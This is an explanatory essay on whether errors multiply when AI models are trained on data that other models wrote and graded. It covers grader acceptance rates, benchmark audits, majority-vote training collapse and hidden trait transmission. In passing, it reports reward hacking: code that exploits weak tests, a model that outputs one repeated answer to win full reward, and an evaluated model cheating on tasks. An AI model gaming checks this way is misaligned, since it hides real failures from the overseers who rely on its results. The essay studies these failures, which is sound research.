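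People must also check rejected items to estimate t and f themselves. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a grader's two acceptance rates from a small set of human labels and accounts for their uncertainty. That uncertainty can be large. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 unfiltered answers contain about 20 wrong ones. If the grader accepts one of them, the true f could be between about 0.1% and 25%. Measuring G would need such labels too.

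### What audits found in checked benchmarks

Some of the best-documented audits are of benchmarks, the problem sets developers use to test their models. The benchmarks' automatic tests resemble the checkers developers use in training, and experts had reviewed several of the benchmarks before publication.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had selected problems that were likely to be flawed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the 500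 problems, or 16%, had flaws that the first review had missed or left in.

Most of these flaws cause tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

Such tests lower t, the share of correct items that pass, but they don't raise f, the share of wrong items that pass, and they may leave the ratio f/t unchanged. If only one program in ten happens to use the required name, the test rejects 90% of correct programs and 90% of the wrong ones that would otherwise have passed. The developer loses data, but errors are no more common in what is left. The exception is a model that has memorised the expected solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI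 considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to release notes it had apparently seen in training. Training on whatever passes such tests would favour memorised answers.

Tests that accept wrong work raise f, and OpenAI's first audit was unlikely to find them because it covered only problems that a model kept failing. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports a second OpenAI audit, is more informative. It covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

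The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the automated review missed more than half of the flaws that raise f. Both figures could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

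Auditors also disagree about what counts as broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who audited the whole set reports that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This category is narrower than OpenAI's because a task whose tests are too easy to pass is still solvable.

A small audit can greatly underestimate the error rate, as happened with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians reviewed every problem, and a second review of a random subsample found errors in about one in 20, according to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems,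 correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

If 42% of the problems were already wrong in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight, so their hit rate h was about 0.12 instead of 0.8. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark has grown since then and the later review may have counted smaller faults. But at a hit rate of 0.12, an audit of 1,000 items would have an 11% chance of finding a class of error that affects 0.1% of items, compared with 55% at a hit rate of 0.8.

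A wrong reference answer makes the checker reject the correct answer and accept one particular wrong answer, so it affects t and f differently than a strict test does. FrontierMath's answers are so hard to guess that a model will rarely match a wrong reference answer by chance. It is more likely to match one by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the problem, and the checker then rewards that mistake.

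### How reliable are the auditors?

Experts are scarce, so developers may instead hire crowd workers, who do small tasks through online platforms. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers classified texts from 14 published studies. On both easy and difficult tasks, the workers agreed with human coders less often than language models did. They also disagreed with each other more on ambiguous texts. For tasks like these, having crowd workers audit a model grader could add more errors than it removes.

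*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people and models could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Crowd workers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time. Local students were right 80.8% of the time, although the difference was not statistically significant in this small sample, and they cost $68.75 per 100 answers. At that price, auditing 2.6 million items would cost about $1.8 million. A large developer could afford that for short texts, but proofs and software patches take much longer to check, and far fewer people can check them.

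Some paid annotators also use a chatbot to do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33–46% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of 100 had noticed workers doing this. They conclude that it is not yet possible to reliably distinguish human answers from ones written with a model's help. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

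The practice extends to people who train commercial models. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to contractors who described dismissals for using AI. According to internal documents, the people who review contractors' work were not to use AI themselves, or AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. *New Scientist* interviewed workers with similar stories. One had used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job catching others who did so, according to HuffPost Greece's account of the magazine's report, *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. These accounts are anonymous and don't show how common the practice is. The estimates from crowd work concern writing tasks, and chatbot use would be even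 harder to detect in a bare verdict of "correct" or "wrong".

If an auditor copies a chatbot's verdict, the audit becomes another model grader, which may make the same mistakes as the first. In the example with 1,000 labels, suppose that a third of the human verdicts are copied from the second grader. The measured correction then shrinks from 5 points to about 3.3, and the estimated error rate falls from 31% to 29.3%. The estimate is less accurate but looks more precise, because the grader agrees more often with the verdicts recorded as human, which reduces the margin of error from 1.6 points to about 1.4.

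### Human labels that trained a grader

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, describes using human labels for repair. Its model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which a program can't check by comparing a final answer. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample of these proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the researchers trained a model grader to predict the scores.

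This grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for made-up reasons. So the mathematicians also scored the grader's written criticisms, and the researchers trained a second grader to judge whether the criticisms were justified. With its help, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second grader itself measured that quality. The accuracy of the first grader's scores stayed the same.

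The first grader then supplied the rewards for training the proof writer. Human labelling slowed as the proofs got harder, so the researchers automated it. The first grader examined each new proof several times, and the second grader checked every problem it reported. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no reported problem held up, it got a 1. The remaining proofs went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure.

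Repeated checking works well against errors that the grader sometimes misses. If it spots a flaw 10% of the time, 32 attempts have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But, as with repeated votes, it doesn't help if the grader never recognises the flaw. The proof is then labelled 1, and the next grader learns from that label. The models' shared origins make such failures more likely, because the proof writer starts each round as a copy of the grader, and from the second round the new grader starts from a model that combines both skills.

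Mathematicians graded the final model's best proofs, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. Errors had evidently not built up enough to stop the model from solving hard problems. But the researchers selected these proofs from many candidates after extensive checking, so the results don't show whether a rare kind of false step became more common in the two rounds without human labels.

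Labels can also come from a program. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs step by step, to label 152,000 steps in 10,634 ordinary-language proofs. A small Qwen grader trained on these labels judged 74.7% of steps correctly in a separate test set, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on PRM800K, which has human labels. The test set came from the same project, which may have favoured the Lean-trained grader, but that grader also scored higher on three of four outside benchmarks.

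## Why may the gain differ from one domain to another?

The share of wrong items that pass the grader (f) depends on the subject, because a computer can test a program by running it, but there is no such test for a joke. The transmission factor (k) also depends on the subject. A bad programming habit can affect thousands of programs, while a wrong opening year for one bridge mostly affects texts about that bridge. The evidence for an error gain below 1 is strongest in formal mathematics, and the clearest signs of a gain above 1 come from mathematics without a checker.

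Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't. They rank grading signals from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of itself, and observe that stronger signals go with greater improvement. This ranking is a useful guide, but it isn't enough to determine the error gain, because a model can improve overall while one type of error becomes more common.

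Few researchers have compared domains using the same model and method. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model through up to 20 improvement cycles on 63 tasks in each of three domains. Scores rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% on questions that test truthfulness. The order fits the survey, but the evidence is weak. The paper gives both 27.5% and 91.5% as the share of tasks that converged, and doesn't make clear whether the model was retrained or only revised its answers.

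### Formal mathematics

When a model writes a proof in Lean, the proof assistant checks every step. Apart from bugs in the checker, f is zero for false steps, so G is zero too, whatever the value of k. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that software engineers have long had the same problem, since a proof that a program meets its specification is little help if the specification is wrong.

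*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of two faulty Lean versions of a calculus theorem, both of which current translation pipelines accept as valid output. By the theorem, every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges) reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. The first version omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the statement false for the empty set. The second gets the logic backwards, claiming only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same.

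These two mistakes affect a training loop differently. No model can prove the false version, so the checker rejects every attempt and the developer loses only one training problem. The trivial version is very easy to prove. Suppose a model can prove 40% of correctly translated theorems and all of the trivial ones. Then f/t is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the checker makes mistranslations more common in the training set.

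*The Faithfulness Gap* warns that faulty statements could also spread through shared libraries of theorems, where later proofs rely on them. The false version could spread this way only if someone added it without a proof. The trivial version would have a valid proof, but people or models might cite it as the real theorem.

Such mistakes occur even in well-known collections. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 problems in a widely used benchmark were impossible to solve as stated because of translation errors such as missing brackets. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists subtler traps, such as the rule that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Some errors were already in the mathematical literature, where a typo had spread from one text to the next. Those errors belong to b, the new errors, in the formula for the next generation.

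Translation can also hide a mistake in an argument. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the Lean version wouldn't compile until the system fixed it, despite instructions to keep the student's meaning. If Lean then proves the repaired step, the student's wrong step passes. For incorrect steps in ordinary-language proofs, f could therefore be around 10% instead of zero.

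Whether mistranslations multiply depends on what the successor learns from them. If it learns only to write Lean proofs, it learns little from a proof of a trivial theorem, but nothing false. If it also learns to translate, from pairs of ordinary and formal statements, it may copy the mistranslations. The case for a gain below 1 is very strong for false steps in formal proofs, although it rests more on how the checker works than on experiments over many generations. There is no good evidence on whether the gain for translation errors is above or below 1.

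### Mathematics without a checker

Most mathematical problems in training data are in ordinary language, and many have no reference answer. A common substitute is a majority vote, in which the model answers a question several times and its most frequent answer becomes the label. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop that also generates its own questions. The loop starts with two copies of the same model, a "Challenger" and a "Solver". The Challenger writes questions, and training rewards it most for those on which the Solver gives its majority answer half the time. The Solver then trains on the majority answers, and the cycle repeats.

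In each round, the Challenger wrote 8,000 questions and the Solver answered each ten times. The researchers kept a question only if between three and seven of its answers matched the most common answer. After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to about 49.

Meanwhile, the labels got worse. The researchers checked them on 200 questions from each round, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. They also tested the untrained model and the Solver from each round on all three sets.

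| Questions from | Correct labels | Untrained model | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 2 | Solver after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 79% | 48.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Round 2 | 69% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| Round 3 | 63% | 44.0% | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% |

The share of wrong labels rose from 21% to 31% and then to 37%, which gives ratios of 1.48 and 1.19. In a separate check with Google's Gemini as the judge, the share was 29%, 44%, 51% and 58% over four rounds, with ratios of 1.51, 1.17 and 1.13. All five ratios are above 1, but that may not mean the loop is supercritical.

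But the questions also got harder. The Solver from round 1 answered 59% of the first set correctly and only 47% of the third. Each row of the table avoids this problem by comparing different Solvers on the same questions. On the first set, accuracy went from 59% to 57% to 61%, even though the later Solvers trained on labels that were wrong more often. The other two rows look similar. With 200 questions per set, each figure is uncertain by several points, but there is no sign that errors grew on a fixed set of questions. Most of the rise in wrong labels probably came from the harder questions.

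The 4-billion-parameter model's average score peaked at 49.1 after the third round of the loop and fell to 46.5 after the fourth. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels were the main cause. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the larger model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. They suggest that the models may have lost diversity or amplified their own biases.

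The loop did worse when a single model played both roles. Its score peaked after the first round, and the share of correct labels fell from 63% to 33% by the third. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. If so, this is another case of a generator and grader making the same mistakes.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports a more dramatic failure. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on existing problems with the answers hidden. The model answered each problem 32 times, and reinforcement learning rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. On two of three problem sets, the model did about as well as one trained on the true answers, and its accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled.

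The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 mostly competition-level problems. Accuracy rose for about 400–600 training steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned it full reward because all 32 answers agreed.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) records a similar case in science. A small Qwen model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel.

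A vote can cause both the early progress and the later trouble because the gain depends on how common a mistake already is. This was also true when a model checked its own answers about the bridge, but a vote makes the effect stronger. Suppose a majority of 31 votes decides between one right and one wrong answer, and the next model gives the wrong answer as often as the vote picks it. The gain is then close to zero if 10% of the current model's answers are wrong, but about 4.5 if half are. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a related result, that a model trained by reinforcement learning with majority votes ends up always giving the answer that was most likely at the start, whether or not it is correct.

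Hard questions are therefore riskier than easy ones. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, the collapse came much later or not at all during the experiment. (The R-Zero filter selects questions with closely split votes, so it may favour exactly those where the gain is highest.)

The voting arithmetic explains how a wrong answer can take over one question, but not how the same answer spreads to thousands of others. That spread requires a high k, which is plausible here because always giving one answer is simpler than solving hard problems.

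The best evidence that feedback was the cause comes from another of their experiments, in which they had the original model label all the problems once and kept those labels fixed. Many labels were presumably wrong, but the model being trained couldn't change them by changing its answers. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. The gain was therefore probably above 1 late in the DAPO run, although the researchers didn't measure it.

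Majority votes don't always end this way. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method in which the model labels a pool of existing problems and trains on a selection that gets harder over time. The share of correct labels in the pool rose steadily over three rounds. It is still unclear when a vote can replace a checker, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). The gain is probably below 1 while most votes are correct, and can rise above 1 on hard problems or after long training.

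### Code

Tests can run a program on only some of its possible inputs. Suppose a program that handles dates fails only on 29 February, which is one day in 1,461. Twenty tests with randomly chosen dates would miss the mistake 98.6% of the time. If the tests accept every correct program, f/t is about 0.99, which is almost as bad as having no tests. Adding a test for 29 February would reduce f to zero.

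The gain for a programming error therefore depends on whether the tests check for it. If a model writes the tests, they may omit the same case that the generating model missed. Programmers who use the code could find the error later, but several generations of models may have trained on it by then. Programs that exploit weaknesses in the tests add to the risk, because they are more likely to pass than honest attempts.

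Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives an early example of what tests can do. Training the largest Llama 3 model on programs it had written itself didn't help and could even make it worse. When engineers ran and tested the programs and let the model correct its mistakes, it could learn from its own output. The comparison is useful because the same model wrote the programs in both cases, but it covers one model's training, not a series of generations.

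In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model invents its own programming tasks and solves them, and a program runs the code to check both the tasks and the answers. Because the result of running the code doesn't depend on the model's answer, a wrong answer about what a program does can't become the label, whereas it can in a majority vote.

This did not produce faster progress than R-Zero's voting when Huang and colleagues compared the two methods. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 46.4 on mathematics benchmarks with Absolute Zero and 49.9 with R-Zero, and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 52.7 and 53.7. R-Zero trains directly on mathematics, which may explain its lead. On tests of general reasoning, each method scored higher on some models. Scores after a few rounds are also poor evidence about the gain, because a loop with many wrong labels can lead for a while, and one with better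 labels may only overtake it later.

The gain is probably below 1 for errors that the tests trigger. The evidence for this is fairly good, because a program that fails its tests never enters the training set. For errors the tests don't cover, the checker has almost no effect, so the gain depends mainly on k and the real data and could be above or below 1.

### Facts

A grader can check a fact by looking it up or by relying on what it has learned. *The Future of Facts* studied the second method and found that models in all four families could recognise an invented fact before they could produce it, although in at least one small model production never fully caught up with recognition.

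The gap between recognising facts and producing them was not visible in the training loss, which can fall smoothly while the gap opens and closes. A developer who watches only the loss wouldn't know whether a model is ready to grade facts or to write about them.

The researchers then continued training on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed quickly. Their ability to recognise those facts declined slowly and levelled off much higher, and larger models kept more of it. Forgetting therefore creates new errors in what a model writes, but the same model, used as a grader, may still be able to reject many of them.

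Corrections worked less well. The researchers took models that had learned a fact and trained them on the same sentences with a different answer. The models soon gave only the new answer, but they accepted both answers as correct. The training data contained no statement that the old answer was wrong.

Suppose this happens with the bridge from the first example. A model has learned that the bridge opened in 1913, and developers correct this by training the model on pages with the correct date, 1931. The model now writes 1931 but still accepts 1913 when another model writes it, so f/t for that mistake is close to 1. The error would look fixed in a test of the model's own answers, but the model is still a bad grader for it. Whether the mistake spreads further depends on whether another model or an older dataset still supplies the wrong date.

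The researchers tested whether larger models behave in the same way by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models and Google's Gemini 3 models about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Websites cover some of these subjects much more than others. The models could both give and recognise the right answer for recent stock prices, but could do neither for poorly covered facts. For facts with moderate coverage, they could recognise more right answers than they could give. The models were never good at both tasks for lottery numbers.

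For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores (t = 0.80) and 12% of wrong ones (f = 0.12), so f/t = 0.15. With k = 1.5, no real data and no audits, the gain would be roughly 0.23, well below 1.

This is probably too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model is likely to rate its own mistakes as more plausible. A test with the weekly American pop charts supports this. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. So f depends on how close the mistake is to the truth.

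Using a second company's model as the grader would solve only part of the problem. On stock prices, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but their failures coincided more than twice as often as they would by chance. If each model fails on 10% of questions and their failures coincide exactly twice as often as by chance, the second would fail on 20% of the questions the first got wrong, so it could still catch most of the errors. Stock prices are well documented, though, and the overlap may be larger for obscure facts.

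Smaller graders are cheaper, but when developers distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, the small model stays fairly good at accepting true statements and gets worse at rejecting false ones. This raises f more than it lowers t. Giving the models more time to reason didn't meaningfully improve their overall accuracy as graders. The smallest GPT-5.4 model often declined to answer questions about poorly covered facts, which was sensible because it would rarely have been right, but it was less cautious when judging other answers.

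None of these experiments trained a second generation on the output of the first, so they measure only parts of the gain. The gain is probably below 1 for well-covered facts, because graders recognise them and many human-written pages give the right answer. For obscure facts and corrected facts, the grader may be nearly useless and real data may be scarce. Each mistake about such a fact affects few questions, so even a gain above 1 would stop mattering fairly soon for any one fact, but there is still a danger because there are a great many obscure facts.

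### Style, values and behaviour

No outside test can determine how often a model should mention goblins. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a reward used in training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, this reward scored answers with such creatures higher than similar answers without them.

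The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that mentions of "gremlin" rose by 52%, and that mentions of goblins increased even more after GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of all the other modes combined, though the habit also spread to those modes.

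If an unwanted goblin counts as an error, this grader had an f/t above 1, because it favored answers with the error. The habit could also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI explained that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. GPT-5.5, which began training before OpenAI found the cause, also had the habit.

This looks like an error class with a gain above 1, but the reward added new goblins every time developers used it, so their number could have risen even with a gain below 1. Removing the reward but leaving the old outputs in the training data would have shown whether the goblins kept increasing without it. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature words. That was a sensible way to get rid of the goblins, but we can't infer the gain from the result because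 the reward and the training data changed together.

A word search can find goblins, but some traits leave no visible trace in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in a 2025 study of what they call subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any that didn't fit the required format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. Although the data contained only numbers, the new model became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way.

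A grader that reads such numbers one sequence at a time finds nothing wrong with them, so it accepts sequences from the owl-loving model as readily as any others, and f/t is 1. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models didn't share a base model, which limits the danger for a successor trained from scratch or from a different family's model. But developers often fine-tune copies of one base model and use some of them to teach others, as NVIDIA did with its specialist teachers. In that case, a hidden trait could pass through every filter. The experiments show that traits can be transmitted, but not whether a trait gets stronger or weaker over several generations.

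For open-ended writing, researchers sometimes use a model from another developer as a fixed reference. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge model to the two roles in R-Zero and has the loop produce its own labels for which of two answers is better. In each round, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the same answers. As the tasks got harder, both answers tended to be weak and closer in quality, which makes it harder to tell which is better.

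A fixed outside judge can show whether the preferences of models in the loop are drifting but, like any fixed reference, it can't show whether its own standards are good. There is good evidence that habits and traits can pass between models, but not enough to say whether the gain for style and behaviour is usually above or below 1.

### When errors cross from one domain to another

Comparing separate gains for each domain could be misleading, because developers train one model on all of these domains together, and training on one subject affects performance on others.

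R-Zero offers some evidence for this. The training questions were all mathematical, yet the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2. Huang and colleagues then repeated the training without the filter that removed questions with too much or too little agreement among the answers. The mathematics average was 47.4 instead of 49.1, and the general reasoning average was only 26.7. The model lost about a quarter of its improvement in mathematics and nearly all of its improvement in general reasoning.

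The researchers think the unfiltered data contained more ambiguous or badly posed questions. If they are right, bad mathematical data did more harm outside mathematics than within it. However, the filter also changed how difficult the questions were, so the result doesn't clearly show that errors spread from mathematics to other domains. The goblins are a clearer example, because they spread from one personality to others that had not received the reward.

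The matrix of error classes can include such leaks. Suppose mathematics has a gain of 0.2, style has a gain of 1.1, and each style error also causes 0.1 mathematical errors. An overconfident tone, for example, might lead a model to skip steps in a calculation. Then

next maths errors = 0.2 × maths errors + 0.1 × style errors

next style errors = 1.1 × style errors

Style errors grow by 10% per generation. Mathematical errors would quickly die out without the leak from style, which keeps adding new ones. In the long run, mathematical errors also grow by 10% per generation, with one for every nine style errors. Even a perfect mathematical grader, which removed every inherited mathematical error, would lower their number by only about 18% if the errors caused by style still got through. Mathematical errors would still grow at the same rate until the developer fixed the style problem. A developer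 who tested only mathematics might wrongly blame the mathematical grader for this growth.

Nobody has measured these leaks between domains for a production model. Some may help, as in R-Zero, where better mathematics improved general reasoning. If the harmful leaks are small, the separate gains remain a good guide for the first few generations. Over a longer period, errors in mathematics or code can still grow despite a low gain there if more errors keep arriving from a domain with a gain above 1.

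## Why is the gain of today's pipelines unmeasured, and how could it be measured?

No developer appears to have published an error gain for a production pipeline in any domain. The closest published figures come from chains of small fine-tuned models, some with harmless quirks such as a fondness for owls. Outsiders lack the data to calculate the gain. Developers have the data but would still need to run an experiment, because they can't tell from the error rates of successive models how many errors each model passed on.

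### What developers disclose

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document about the model's training, tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lists information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, which Anthropic also lists for Sonnet 5.5. The card mentions cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification. But it doesn't give the figures needed to calculate G, which are the share of real data and the rates at which the filters accept right and wrong items. Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training section of the card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

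Developers that sell models in the European Union also publish a summary of the training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "model dependencies" as "Not applicable". That entry probably concerns models built by modifying another released model, so it doesn't show whether other models wrote or graded the training data. AIAL, a research group that grades these summaries, gives a separate score for synthetic data on its page *Claude Opus 5*. It finds that Anthropic's summaries mostly describe the training data in general terms.

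NVIDIA discloses far more about its Nemotron models, including the token share of each data category and the names of many generators and graders. But r is still unknown, because the largest category combines human web pages with synthetic ones. The published training data contain only items that passed the filters. An outsider could sample them to estimate q, the error rate among accepted items, but would also need the rejected items to estimate t and f. To get both kinds, someone could generate new answers with the model NVIDIA published from its chat training, run the published grader from that training on them, and check the accepted and rejected answers by hand.

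Nobody outside the companies can make this measurement for the flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), customers can use them only through the companies' own interfaces and cannot download them. Outsiders can collect the models' answers, but they don't have the graders that chose the training data.

An open developer's records can also have gaps when it trains on the output of a closed developer's model. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where training data come from, warns that training one model on another's output adds a second layer of unknown sources. For example, NVIDIA can publish every question that a Qwen model wrote for it, but not the training data that led that model to state that a bridge opened in 1913.

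### Why past releases don't reveal the gain

Even a developer with complete internal records would have trouble measuring the gain, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training methods, real data and graders. All of these changes affect the error rate, whether or not old errors multiply.

For example, suppose 4% of a model's answers are wrong. Most of these mistakes are unrelated to the training loop, but 0.1% of all answers contain a mistake that the grader shares, and this mistake has a gain of 1.2. The next model is larger and makes half as many of the other mistakes. Its total error rate falls to 2.07%, even though the shared mistake has grown to 0.12%. If both trends continued, the total would fall for six generations and start to rise in the seventh.

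Statistical adjustment can't fix this with so few models. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 in November. Four releases give three comparisons, and more than three things may have changed each time. Releases also aren't the same as generations. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of what Anthropic calls Model 3, and the company already uses a Model 4 internally. Outsiders don't know which of these models wrote training data for which.

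Errors can also come from other companies' models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, point out that the internet is a common source of training data and increasingly contains generated text. If many websites carry a wrong date for the bridge that a competitor's model generated, the date may appear in a developer's next model without having come from its last one. Burtsev describes a similar problem with capabilities, in that rapid progress alone can't show whether improvements are reproducing themselves.

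Anthropic's risk ratings show that comparing releases can be misleading. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the company had rated the alignment risk of Fable 5 as very low and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, one step worse. Someone looking for inherited misbehaviour might conclude that it had grown between models.

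In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic instead attributes the change to its own greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The new rating dates from Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), whose chapter on misalignment covers Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, so the rating apparently changed without any change to the model.

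The rating also combines several judgements, such as how likely severe unknown misalignment is and whether safeguards would limit the harm, so nobody could calculate a gain from it. But the gain matters to the rating, because one of Anthropic's supporting claims is that experience with its earlier models makes severe unknown misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This inference is reasonable if bad traits fade or stay level from one model to the next, but weaker if they grow.

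### How many items would people have to check?

Even the simple ratio of two generations' error rates takes a lot of checking. Suppose that both rates are about 2%, and a developer wants to know the ratio to within 5%. If people check n items from each generation and p is the error rate, the 95% margin of error, relative to the ratio, is about

1.96 × √(2(1 − p)/(np))

With p = 0.02, this becomes 1.96 × √(98/n). Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

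n = 98 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 150,000

Each sample would contain about 3,000 errors. The samples have to grow as models get better, and at an error rate of 1% the developer would need about 304,000 items from each generation. Local students in the pronoun study cost $68.75 per 100 answers, so checking two samples of 150,000 at that rate would cost about $206,000. A large company could afford that, but the price is for very short texts and one opinion per item.

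The result would still be the observed ratio, which differs from the marginal gain G whenever the second model makes new errors. A large sample also doesn't correct for changes in the share of errors that auditors catch. Suppose they catch 80% of the errors in one generation but only 70% in the next, because the newer model writes more convincingly. A true ratio of 1.05 would then be measured as 0.92.

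The scoring rule can matter even more. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, so when comparing two generations of models, a change in how evaluators treat cheating could outweigh any effect of the training loop.

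A general benchmark can't replace counting errors by class, because some problems can worsen well before the benchmark score drops much. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tracked language models through repeated training on synthetic text. A measure of unequal treatment, based on short biographies, generally worsened before the models' scores dropped significantly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Models trained on human-written text showed a different pattern.

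### Planting errors in one of two copies

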